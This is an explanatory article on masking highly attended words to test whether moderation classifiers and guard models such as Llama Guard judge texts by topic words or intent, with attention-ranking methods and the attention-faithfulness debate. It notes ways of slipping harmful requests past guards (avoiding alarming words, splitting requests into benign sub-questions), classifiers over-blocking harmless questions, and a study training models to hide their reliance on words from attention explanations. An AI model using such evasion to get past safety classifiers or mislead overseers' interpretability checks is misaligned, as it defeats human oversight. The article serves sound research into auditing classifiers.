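# Masking attended words to test whether moderation classifiers rely on topic or intent

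## Topic words, intent and the moderation classifier

A moderation classifier is a model that labels text as acceptable or unacceptable under a policy. Websites use these classifiers to catch threats and hate speech in posts and comments. Companies that offer chatbots run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and classifiers used this way are usually called guard models. Most current ones are transformers, the kind of neural network used in today's large language models.

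Moderation classifiers learn from texts labelled as harmful or harmless, but the labels do not include the reason. Threats often contain words like "kill" and "bomb", so a classifier can do well by detecting either the writer's intent or just the vocabulary. Test texts in which the two occur together cannot be used to determine which one it detects. One way to find out is to mask the words the model attends to most, making them unavailable to it, and check whether its classification changes.

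### From tokens to a harm score

A transformer takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Google's BERT model (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), adds information about its position in the text, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, followed by a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at a position after the last layer is called its final hidden state. It depends on the original token at that position and on the information that the attention steps brought in from other positions.

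The attention step comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. From the vector at each position the layer computes three new ones: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is then

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

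where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the query and the key point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops these products from growing with the length of the vectors. The rest of the formula is the softmax function, which makes every number positive and scales them all to sum to one. Suppose position $i$ can draw on three tokens and the scaled products are 2, 0 and 0: the first token gets about 79 per cent of the weight and the other two split the rest. The output at position $i$ is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

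An attention weight is a share, so some token always has the largest one, even in a text where no word matters much. Each layer also runs several attention computations side by side, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which makes 144 separate weights from any one position to any other. Reporting "the attention on *kill*" as a single number therefore requires choosing how to combine these weights. Researchers also disagree about whether a large weight means that the model used the word.

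To get from hidden states to a verdict, the classifier picks out one vector $h$ and computes

$$p = \operatorname{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ hold numbers learned in training and $p$ contains one probability per label. The probability of the harmful label is the harm score, somewhere between 0 and 1. An operator sets a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, describes the usual practice: fix a small false-positive rate (the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags), then see how much of the harmful text it still catches.

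### Encoders and guard models

The two main designs differ in which vector they use as $h$.

BERT is an encoder in which every position can attend to every other. It places a special classification token, which stands for no word, in front of each text, and a classifier built on BERT takes that token's final hidden state as $h$. Devlin and colleagues note that this vector is not a meaningful representation of the sentence until the model is trained further on a task. After such training, the model gathers the information it needs for the label at this token, so the token's attention weights are the obvious ones to inspect.

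According to *GLiNER Guard* (2026), many of the strongest open guard models are instead decoders, and encoders are used mainly for narrower jobs such as spotting prompt injection (text that covertly gives instructions to a language model). In a decoder, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The model sets the products for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. A special token at the front would be useless here because it couldn't attend to any of the text after it. Only the last position can attend to the whole text, so the verdict has to come from there.

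The standard example is Llama Guard, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues built at Meta (*Llama Guard*, 2023). Its input has four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's or the chatbot's messages, a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and a description of the output format. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token, and the harm score is the probability it gives to "unsafe" as the first token. In the formula above, $h$ is the final hidden state at the last position and $W$ has a row for every token in the vocabulary (152,064 in *SEALGuard* (2025), a guard for Southeast Asian languages that works the same way). Nearly all those rows are irrelevant to the verdict, so guard models often take just the probabilities of the two label tokens and rescale them to sum to one, as *Granite Guardian* (2024) explains.

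This has two consequences for masking. First, the last position of a guard model attends to the policy and the instructions as well as to the user's words, so a raw list of its most attended words may include "violence" because the word appears in the policy. Second, a decoder's hidden state at a word does not depend on the words after it. If two questions both begin "How do I kill" and then diverge, the hidden state at "kill" is identical in both at every layer, provided the text before the questions is also identical. The decoder can only distinguish the questions at later positions. In an encoder, the state at "kill" may already reflect the words that follow it.

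Some models fit neither description. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) uses an encoder that pools the hidden states of all the tokens through one more attention layer. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) is a decoder with a two-label $W$ in place of the vocabulary rows, which gives it a harm score after every token of a chatbot's answer. Only six of its 24 layers have ordinary attention weights to rank by. The other 18 use linear attention, which carries a running state from token to token. Na also discusses guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict. For those, masking a word in the user's text can change the verdict by changing the reasoning.

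### Topic words, intent, context and shortcuts

A topic word indicates what a text is about but not what the writer intends. Names of weapons, drugs and religions are topic words. "Kill" also counts as one here because it suggests a text may be about violence, but the writer's intent depends on what is to be killed.

Intent is what the writer is trying to do or obtain, as a careful reader would infer it from the text and its setting. Careful readers don't always agree on it. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had annotators infer the user's goal from the prompt alone, state it in one sentence and judge whether the prompt was harmful. The prompts were deliberately difficult, and the annotators agreed only moderately on which were safe and which were harmful (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

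Context is everything other than the masked words, including the rest of the sentence, the earlier conversation, the speaker and the setting. Some of this context never reaches the classifier.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it in the world. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) diagram two routes from the text to the verdict, an intended one through the writer's intention and an unintended one through keywords. Topic words are the obvious candidates for shortcuts, but other words can also serve as shortcuts. In the training examples the paper shows, the harmless prompts are questions and the harmful ones are commands, so a classifier could learn to treat "How" as a sign that a prompt is safe.

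### Four combinations of vocabulary and intent

Vocabulary can be sensitive or neutral, and intent can be harmful or harmless. Two hypothetical extreme classifiers help sort these cases, one that tracks only words and one that tracks only intent.

| Vocabulary | Intent | Example | Tracks words | Tracks intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | Harmful | (B) "How do I kill my neighbour without getting caught?" | Harmful | Harmful |
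| Sensitive | Harmless | (A) "How do I kill a running process without rebooting?" | Harmful | Acceptable |
| Neutral | Harmful | "How do I get into my neighbour's flat while she is away without her noticing?" | Acceptable | Harmful |
| Neutral | Harmless | "How do I reset my router without losing my settings?" | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The classifiers give different verdicts only on the two middle rows, so they will score about equally on a benchmark made up mostly of texts like those in the first and last rows.

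Questions A and B share their topic word and differ in intent. (A "process" is a running computer program, and "kill" is the ordinary technical term for stopping one.) Both open with "How do I", so neither the topic word nor the question form can explain a difference in verdict. The contrast between "kill a Python process" and "kill a person" comes from Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023). Their test set, *XSTest*, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, and 200 unsafe counterparts that they made by changing the safe prompts as little as possible. The safe prompts come in ten types. Some rely on a second meaning of a word ("execute a plan"), some on a harmless target ("kill weeds"), and some on a harmless setting such as a video game. Röttger and colleagues call excessive sensitivity to particular words or phrases "lexical overfitting". They wrote the prompts to test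 whether chatbots refuse too much, and researchers now run guard models on them as well.

The third row needs other sources. Ferrao and colleagues point to malicious requests inside fictional scenarios, role-play and long narratives. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that splits a harmful request into four sub-questions, each benign on its own.

Each middle row corresponds to a kind of error. When a classifier flags question A, it blocks a programmer with an ordinary problem, and the same error will also block people who ask about history, medicine or the plot of a film. Röttger and colleagues observe that a model that refused every prompt would be perfectly harmless but useless. When a classifier passes the question about the flat, it lets through people who have learned to avoid alarming words. Jeon and colleagues report missed harm separately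 from overall accuracy because they regard missing a harmful response as the more serious mistake.

An operator who faces only one of these errors can move the threshold, but that doesn't work when the classifier tracks words. If the programmer's question A scores 0.8 and the burglar's question about the flat scores 0.2, no threshold passes the first and blocks the second. The scores are in the wrong order, and fixing that means changing what the classifier relies on. It is therefore worth knowing whether it relies on words or intent, and error counts on ordinary benchmarks are not enough to show this.

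### The test in five steps

The classifier could judge question B correctly by relying on either topic words or intent. The masking test is meant to show which one it relied on for that text.

1. Score the text. Say that the classifier gives question B a harm score of 0.95 (all the scores in this outline are invented).
2. Rank its words by attention, using the weights from the position where the model reads out its verdict. Say that "kill" comes first.
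3. Mask the top-ranked word or words, by deleting them, putting something neutral in their place, or blocking attention to them inside the model.
4. Score the text again and note how far the score fell and whether it crossed the threshold.
5. Compare with a control: mask the same number of words chosen at random, or the lowest-ranked ones, and see how far the score falls then. Any damage to a sentence can disturb a classifier, and the control shows how much of the fall comes from damage alone.

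With "kill" masked, question B reads "How do I … my neighbour without getting caught?" A reader still suspects harm, because people seldom worry about getting caught doing something innocent. If the score stays at 0.90, the rest of the sentence was enough to produce it. If the score drops to 0.20, but masking a random word instead leaves it at 0.93, the score depended on "kill".

That dependence may be reasonable. With "kill" masked, the question could be about murder, burglary or putting up a fence without a permit, so a reader would be less sure that it involved serious harm, and a sensible classifier's score should fall somewhat too. This includes a classifier that combines "kill" with "neighbour", as any reader does. But if the classifier flags question A with "kill" in place and passes it with the word masked, then the word was enough to cause a false alarm despite "running process"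 and "rebooting" beside it.

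## Turning attention into a list of words to mask

To rank words by attention, the masking test has to combine the weights from all layers and heads into one score per word. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and different methods can put different words at the top of the list.

### Last-layer attention

The simplest score takes the weights that the read-out position $r$ (the classification token in BERT, the last position in a guard model) gives in the last layer $L$ and averages them over the $H$ heads:

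$$s_j = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha^{(L,h)}_{rj}$$

This takes little compute, but the last layer attends to hidden states rather than words, and earlier layers have already mixed information from other positions into each hidden state. A large weight on the position of "process" may therefore bring in information about "kill".

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how much this matters. They trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether the missing verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. Then they replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the first layer, the classification token's attention ranked the tokens in much the same order as these changes did (rank correlation 0.69, where 1 means the same order). In the last layer, the correlation was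 only 0.29.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

The same paper introduced attention rollout, which traces the weights back to the input tokens. Each layer adds the output of its attention step to the vector already at that position, so a position keeps some of its own information. Rollout represents this by adding the identity matrix $I$, in which every position attends only to itself, to the head-averaged attention matrix $W$. Halving the sum makes each row add up to one again:

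$$A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}W^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

The entry $R_{rj}$ is the share of the read-out position that traces back to token $j$, added up over every path through the layers.

Suppose a model has two layers and an input of three tokens: the classification token, "kill" and "process". In layer 1, every position attends to these tokens with weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, respectively. In layer 2, the classification token attends to them with weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Last-layer attention therefore ranks "process" first, well ahead of "kill".

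For rollout, add the identity matrix and halve. Layer 1 becomes

$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

and the classification token's row in layer 2 becomes (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Multiplying that row by the columns of $A^{(1)}$ gives

- "kill": 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.35
- "process": 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25

The remaining 0.40 stays with the classification token. "Kill" now ranks first because the classification token had already received a good deal of information from it in layer 1, and the position of "process" also contains some. A test that masks only the top-ranked word would mask "process" under the first score and "kill" under the second.

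Attention flow uses the same adjusted weights but treats them as the capacities of pipes. A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe allows. In the example, the three paths to "kill" carry 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, for a total of 0.7, and the paths to "process" carry 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, for a total of 0.5. In deeper models the paths share pipes, so adding them up would overcount and a maximum-flow algorithm is needed instead. The computation this takes grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a rival method for explaining transformer outputs, rules out flow for large language models for this reason.

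On the verb task, the last-layer correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and about 0.7 for rollout and flow. Abnar and Zuidema also tested a compact BERT trained to classify sentence sentiment, which is much closer to a moderation classifier. This time they compared the scores with gradients, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The improvement on the verb task may therefore not carry over to moderation classifiers.

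Rollout is still in use. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to image transformers, and *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight the heads instead of averaging them equally. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) use it on models that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*. They warn against reading it as a faithful account of the whole model, since it leaves out the value vectors, the normalisation steps and the small networks between attention steps. They also found that the rows of $R$ grew more alike with depth in their trained models. Where that happens, the list hardly depends on the starting position, so it reveals little about the read-out position in particular. Rollout also does not take the verdict into account, so it gives the same list whether one asks what raised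 the harm score or what lowered it.

Guard models that are decoders pose another difficulty, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, and any share of attention that reaches it stays there. Abnar and Zuidema warn that both of their methods, attention rollout and attention flow, will favour early tokens in decoders, and suggest correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to. When *AtMan* adapted rollout to a decoder and tested it on a question-answering dataset, it reached a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's own method.

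### Weights and vector lengths

An attention weight is only half of what a position receives from a token. The other half is the vector that the weight multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head's output matrix has transformed it. They score each token by the length of its whole contribution, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. A token with weight 0.6 and a vector of length 0.5 scores 0.3. A token with weight 0.2 and a vector of length 3 scores 0.6, so the order reverses.

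Such reversals are systematic in BERT. Separator tokens, which mark the ends of text segments, get very large weights but have short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and length is −0.69 for these tokens and −0.06 for ordinary words. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that common words tend to have shorter vectors than rare ones, while the weights hardly depend on frequency. Multiplying by length will therefore move "the" and "how" down the list and rarer words up.

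This score describes a single attention step, so one still has to combine it across layers. It also ignores the vector's direction, and a long vector can point in a direction that has no effect on the harm score.

### Attention as a Markov chain

*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) treats an attention matrix as a table of transition probabilities, since each row is positive and sums to one. A walker standing on one token moves to another with probability equal to the attention weight the first token gives the second. After one step from the read-out token, the walker's position follows that token's row of weights. After one step from a random token, it follows the column sums of the matrix, scaled to add up to one. After many steps the probabilities settle, and each token's final probability is its score, which the paper calls TokenRank. A token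 scores highly if it receives attention from tokens that also receive a lot of attention.

Google's PageRank ranks web pages in the same way, and TokenRank uses the same occasional random jumps to guarantee a single final distribution. Rollout can also be seen as a random walk, with probabilities that change at every step because each layer has its own matrix.

To test the score, Erel and colleagues masked image patches (the tokens of an image transformer) in order of importance and tracked classification accuracy on 5,000 images. They masked a patch by setting its attention column to minus infinity before the softmax. They did this only in the first half of the layers because masking in more layers made accuracy collapse too quickly, and they never masked the classification token for the same reason. The numbers below are areas under the accuracy curve, relative to the unmasked model, for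 four families of image models. A lower number means accuracy fell faster.

| Order of masking | ViT | CLIP | DINOv1 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Classification token's weights | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Column sums | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| TokenRank | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

All three attention rankings beat random order by a wide margin. TokenRank beat plain column sums by much less, between 0.01 and 0.07. The classification token's weights, which are the obvious choice for a moderation classifier, did worse than column sums in three of the four families.

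These are image models whose patches can all attend to one another. In a decoder, the walker can only move to earlier tokens and can never leave the first one, so without random jumps TokenRank would assign all the weight to the first token.

### Tokens that collect attention whatever the text

Even in an encoder, the top-ranked tokens in a raw attention list are often useless. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT on Wikipedia passages, most 128 tokens long and each containing two separators. If attention were spread evenly, the two separators would receive about 1/64 of it, but in layers 6 to 10 they received over half. Gradients showed that, from layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to separators barely affected the output. Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to separators when its function doesn't apply to the input, which fits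 the short vectors that Kobayashi's group later measured for separators.

Researchers now call such tokens attention sinks. A common explanation is that softmax weights have to sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its attention somewhere. In decoders, it usually goes to the first token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later position can attend to this token, while its own hidden state takes in nothing from other tokens. The first token's meaning doesn't seem to matter. For *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026), researchers inserted a fixed placeholder token during training. It drew attention away from the first token when placed second, but not when placed beyond about the sixteenth position. Full stops, line breaks and words with little meaning can also become sinks, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers*,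 a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026).

The survey gives a formal criterion: token $j$ is a sink if the attention it receives from all positions exceeds $\tau$ times the average,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} > \tau \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_{ik}$$

with 1,000 as an example value for $\tau$. That value can't work on short texts. Every row sums to one, so the average on the right is exactly 1, while the left side cannot exceed the number of tokens $n$. A twenty-token question could never contain a sink by this definition, even if every position gave the first token all its attention. For moderation it is simpler to exclude tokens by type and position.

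Some newer models have weaker sinks. Su and colleagues list Qwen3-Next, which gates the attention output, and GPT-OSS, which has a learned parameter that absorbs surplus attention. But *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tried a learned sink like the one in GPT-OSS and found that the first token still collected a lot of attention in several heads.

### From token scores to a word list

The ranking should exclude separators, the classification token and the first token, but they stay in the text so the model still reads them. Punctuation is harder to decide on because full stops are often attention sinks, while a question mark may affect the verdict if the harmless training prompts were mostly questions.

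A guard model's policy template should also be removed from the list, leaving only the tokens of the message under review. With last-layer attention, the remaining weights can miss some of the influence of the user's words. In Llama Guard, the description of the output format follows the conversation, so its positions can take in information about the user's words and pass it to the last position. Rollout includes this indirect route, which the direct weights from the last position to the user's words leave out.

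The tokenizer splits some words into pieces, so the test needs a rule for scoring them. Clark and colleagues add up the attention to a word's pieces and average the attention from them. About 8 per cent of the words in their data were split. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) instead uses the first piece to represent the whole word. If a rare drug name has three pieces with weights 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, it scores 0.12 by the first method and 0.05 by the second. The choice matters in moderation because slurs, drug names and deliberate misspellings are likely to be split. With either method, the test should mask all of a word's pieces together.

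How many words to mask is another choice. Narasimhan, Shekar and colleagues (2022), in *On Text Style Transfer via Style Masked Language Models*, faced it when they masked the words that make a review positive or negative. They argue against a fixed number of words, because some sentences have fewer relevant words than that and the procedure then masks innocent ones. A fixed share, such as the top 15 per cent, has the same fault. They mask every token whose weight is at least

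$$(1+\lambda)\cdot\frac{1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. With ten tokens and $\lambda = 0.5$ the threshold is 0.15. Sinks have to come out first, and the remaining weights have to be rescaled to sum to one. Otherwise, if separators take 60 per cent of the attention, ten words share the other 40 at an average of 0.04 each, and perhaps none of them reaches the threshold. A fixed number does have one advantage for the masking test, which is that results are easier to compare between texts. With a threshold, the random control must mask as many words in each text as the attention ranking did.

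Words can be ranked within each text or over a whole dataset. A ranking per text can put "kill" first in one question and fifth in another, and it is suited to explaining a particular decision by the classifier. A dataset ranking combines each word's scores over all the texts that contain it and produces one fixed list of words. MASKER, a training method for text classifiers, selects its keywords from attention in this way. Adding up the scores favours common words, while averaging them can rank a word that appeared only once first, so averaging should be limited to words that appear a minimum number of times.

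### Gradients, label statistics and hand-made lists

Another way to choose the words is by gradient score, which measures how much the harm score would change if a token's input vector changed slightly. Unlike attention, the gradient covers the whole path from input to output and is computed for a particular label. But it describes only the effect of tiny changes, and masking a word is a large change.

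Narasimhan and colleagues compared attention with gradients for choosing which words to mask. They used four datasets and an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text in sequence) with attention on top. They masked the selected words and ran a pretrained classifier on the remaining text. On film reviews, its accuracy fell to about 70 per cent after masking by attention and about 82 per cent after masking by plain gradients, even though attention masked less of the text. Attention also outperformed the gradient scores on the other datasets, sometimes narrowly. However, the cut-offs differed between methods, and an LSTM's attention may behave differently from a transformer's.

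Label statistics do not involve the classifier at all. Local mutual information scores a word $w$ by its association with a label $l$ in the training data:

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

Here $p(w,l)$ is the share of all word occurrences that are $w$ in a text with label $l$, $p(l\mid w)$ is the share of $w$'s occurrences that are in texts with that label, and $p(l)$ is the share of all word occurrences that are in such texts. Suppose the data contain 100,000 word occurrences, half of them in harmful texts. "Kill" occurs 400 times, 360 of them in harmful texts, so its score is 0.0036 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.0021 with natural logarithms. A slur that occurs ten times, always in harmful texts, scores 0.0001 × log(1/0.5), or about 0.00007. Ranking by $p(l\mid w)$ alone would put the slur first. LMI scores "kill" about 30 times higher than the slur because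 "kill" appears much more often in the training data.

*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah et al., 2019) used LMI on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against evidence. The phrase most associated with refuted claims was "did not". Few people would have listed that phrase as suspicious, yet a BERT model that saw only the claims, not the evidence, reached 61.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 33.3 per cent for always giving the same answer. Because LMI gives weight to frequency, its top-ranked phrases can also include weak cues. "To be" made the top ten although only half its occurrences were in refuted claims. The LMI analysis that comes with *AmbiFC* (2021), another fact-checking dataset, covers only word pairs that occur more than 50 times.

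A hand-made list contains the words its compilers consider sensitive. It can match the definition of a topic word exactly, and it stays the same for every classifier, but it will miss any shortcut the compilers did not think of.

| Selection | Uses the classifier | Refers to a label | Words it selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Yes | No | Words the model weights |
| Gradients | Yes | Yes | Words to which the score is locally sensitive |
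| LMI | No | Yes | Words the data associate with a label |
| Hand-made list | No | No | Words people consider sensitive |

In "How do I kill my neighbour without getting caught?", "kill" could easily appear on all four lists. "Caught" is less likely to be on a hand-made list, but a classifier might well give it a large weight, and it is better evidence of intent than "kill". If masking "caught" changes the verdict, that doesn't suggest the classifier relies on topic. So researchers using an attention-based test have to report which words they masked, and someone has to sort those words into topic words and others before the result can be evidence of whether the classifier relies on topic or intent.

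## Whether attended words are the words the classifier uses

The masking test assumes that the words a classifier attends to most are the ones that determine its decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it identifies what the model used, whether or not people find it plausible. They have debated since 2019 whether attention is faithful.

Most of the early experiments used an older design than today's moderation classifiers. A BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the text forwards and backwards, produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then passes a weighted average of these states to the classification layer. The model has one attention weight per word, so there is no need to combine weights across layers or heads.

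### Attention compared with the effect of removal

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by leave-one-out score, which measures how much the output changes when each word is deleted in turn. Leave-one-out is itself a masking test on single words, so the second comparison comes close to testing whether the most-attended words are the ones a masking test needs to mask.

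"Attention is not Explanation" measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.34 means the rankings agree on 67 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. On sentences from film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.34 for one class and 0.36 for the other, while τ between attention and leave-one-out averaged 0.27 and 0.32. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, the leave-one-out figures were only 0.06 and 0.20.

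Jain and Wallace do not treat the gradient or leave-one-out ranking as the truth, but those two rankings agreed better with each other than with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. *Order in the Court* (2021) later found low agreement among all the explanation methods it compared on a transformer, so a mismatch with gradients is weak evidence against attention. The mismatch with leave-one-out matters more here because leave-one-out measures the same thing as the masking test.

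The correlation between attention and gradients depended heavily on the network below the attention layer. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a model that processes each word separately, τ rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 on the classification datasets. In that model, the hidden state at "kill" contains information only about "kill".

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights instead of the words. They set chosen weights to zero in a trained model, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the classification layer again. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted the star ratings of reviews, with five or ten classes.

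They first tested the effect of removing a single weight, in models whose last attention layer weighs sentences. Zeroing the largest weight usually changed the output more than zeroing a random one, and when it didn't, the two weights tended to be close. But in 84 to 90 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset, neither change altered the decision.

Next they zeroed weights from the highest-ranked down until the decision changed. If attention were a good ranking, this would take few removals. For every model with an encoder (a network that mixes information between positions before the attention layer), the texts where ranking by gradients needed fewer removals outnumbered those where ranking by attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. With a recurrent encoder over the words of the whole text, changing the decision often required zeroing the weights of a large share of the words. Without an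 encoder, it required far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as gradients.

A short calculation explains the difference. Let $s$ be the score that the classification layer computes from the weighted average, before the softmax, and let $s_j$ be the score it would compute from the hidden state at position $j$ alone. Zeroing $\alpha_j$ and rescaling the other weights changes the score by

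$$\Delta s = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(s - s_j)$$

Suppose "kill" has an attention weight of 0.5 and its position scores 3, and that the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1 when its weight is zeroed. If the other positions average 0, zeroing the weight lowers the total from 1.5 to 0. If the encoder has copied the signal from "kill" to the other positions, so that they average 2.8, the total falls only from 2.9 to 2.8. The signal came from "kill" in both cases. Deleting the word from the text would remove the signal from every position, but zeroing its weight removes only the copy at its own position. Serrano and Smith's finding that decisions often changed only after many weights were zeroed is therefore compatible with a large effect from masking the word itself.

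Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. Later summaries sometimes make the result sound worse. For example, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) claims that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused "catastrophic failures", which goes well beyond what Serrano and Smith reported.

### Different attention, same verdict

In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights but kept the hidden states. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste". They found another set of weights that favoured "was" and gave essentially the same output, 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. They then searched across whole datasets for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with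 the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of 0.69, and often found weights close to that limit.

In one exception, changing the attention did change the output when the model detected diabetes in a hospital discharge summary. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in those summaries are strong evidence of the diagnosis. A slur might be similarly strong evidence for a moderation classifier.

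In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that no model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had picked them separately for each text, while a real attention layer has to compute its weights from the text with one fixed set of parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

They showed that some of the datasets could not settle the question. Making all the attention weights equal lowered the F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news dataset, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes data. Altered weights would be expected to work on any dataset where equal weights work just as well.

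Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to imitate the original's outputs while attending elsewhere. For each text, training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b)$$

where $b$ is the original model and $a$ the imitator. The first term measures how far apart their outputs are, the second how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. This worked, though less dramatically than choosing weights text by text. On long film reviews, an imitator matched the original's F1 score with an average divergence of 0.405.

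To test whether the imitators' weights were as informative as the original model's, each set was given to a simple network that processes each word separately. On the film reviews, the network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with an imitator's weights. The original weights evidently carried some information about which words matter.

This answers the claim that attention weights are arbitrary, but it doesn't refute the low correlations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say they find that part of the original paper convincing. The correlations matter more for the masking test, because the list of words to mask must contain the words whose removal changes the score, even if it isn't the only possible explanation.

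Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked how little attention a model could give to words it needed. They added a penalty to training,

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in \mathcal{I}} \alpha_j\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of words the model should appear to ignore. The penalty is zero when those words get no attention and grows without limit as they approach all of it. The experiments covered a model with no encoder, a BiLSTM and BERT. The BERT results below use the average over heads and $\lambda = 0.1$.

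| Task | Penalised words | Accuracy without them | Ordinary training: accuracy / attention on them | With penalty: accuracy / attention on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | Gender words | 95.0% | 97.2% / 13.9% | 97.2% / 0.01% |
| Gender of a biography's subject | Gender words | 72.8% | 100% / 80.8% | 99.9% / under 0.001% |
| Sentiment, with an irrelevant sentence added | The review itself | 50.4% | 90.8% / 59.0% | 90.9% / under 0.01% |
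| Acceptance to graduate school | Rank and percentile | 68.2% | 74.7% / 2.6% | 76.2% / under 0.1% |

In the third row, BERT classified 91 per cent of texts correctly with almost no measured attention on the review, even though it could only guess without the review. Pruthi and colleagues also showed three graduate students attention maps from the BiLSTM and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students said yes for 66 per cent of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalised model's, although both models relied on gender.

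The experiment shows that low attention to a word does not prove that a classifier ignores it. A company therefore could not use small attention weights on the names of religions to prove that its classifier doesn't rely on them. The experiment does not show that attention is usually misleading, because nobody trains an ordinary moderation classifier with the penalty it used.

### How a transformer can use a word it barely attends to

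In one of their simpler models, a penalised BiLSTM trained to identify gender, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on the pronouns to exactly zero. The model still classified over 99 per cent of biographies correctly because the hidden states of neighbouring words already contained information from the pronouns. The model without an encoder cannot pass information between positions, and its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent in the same test.

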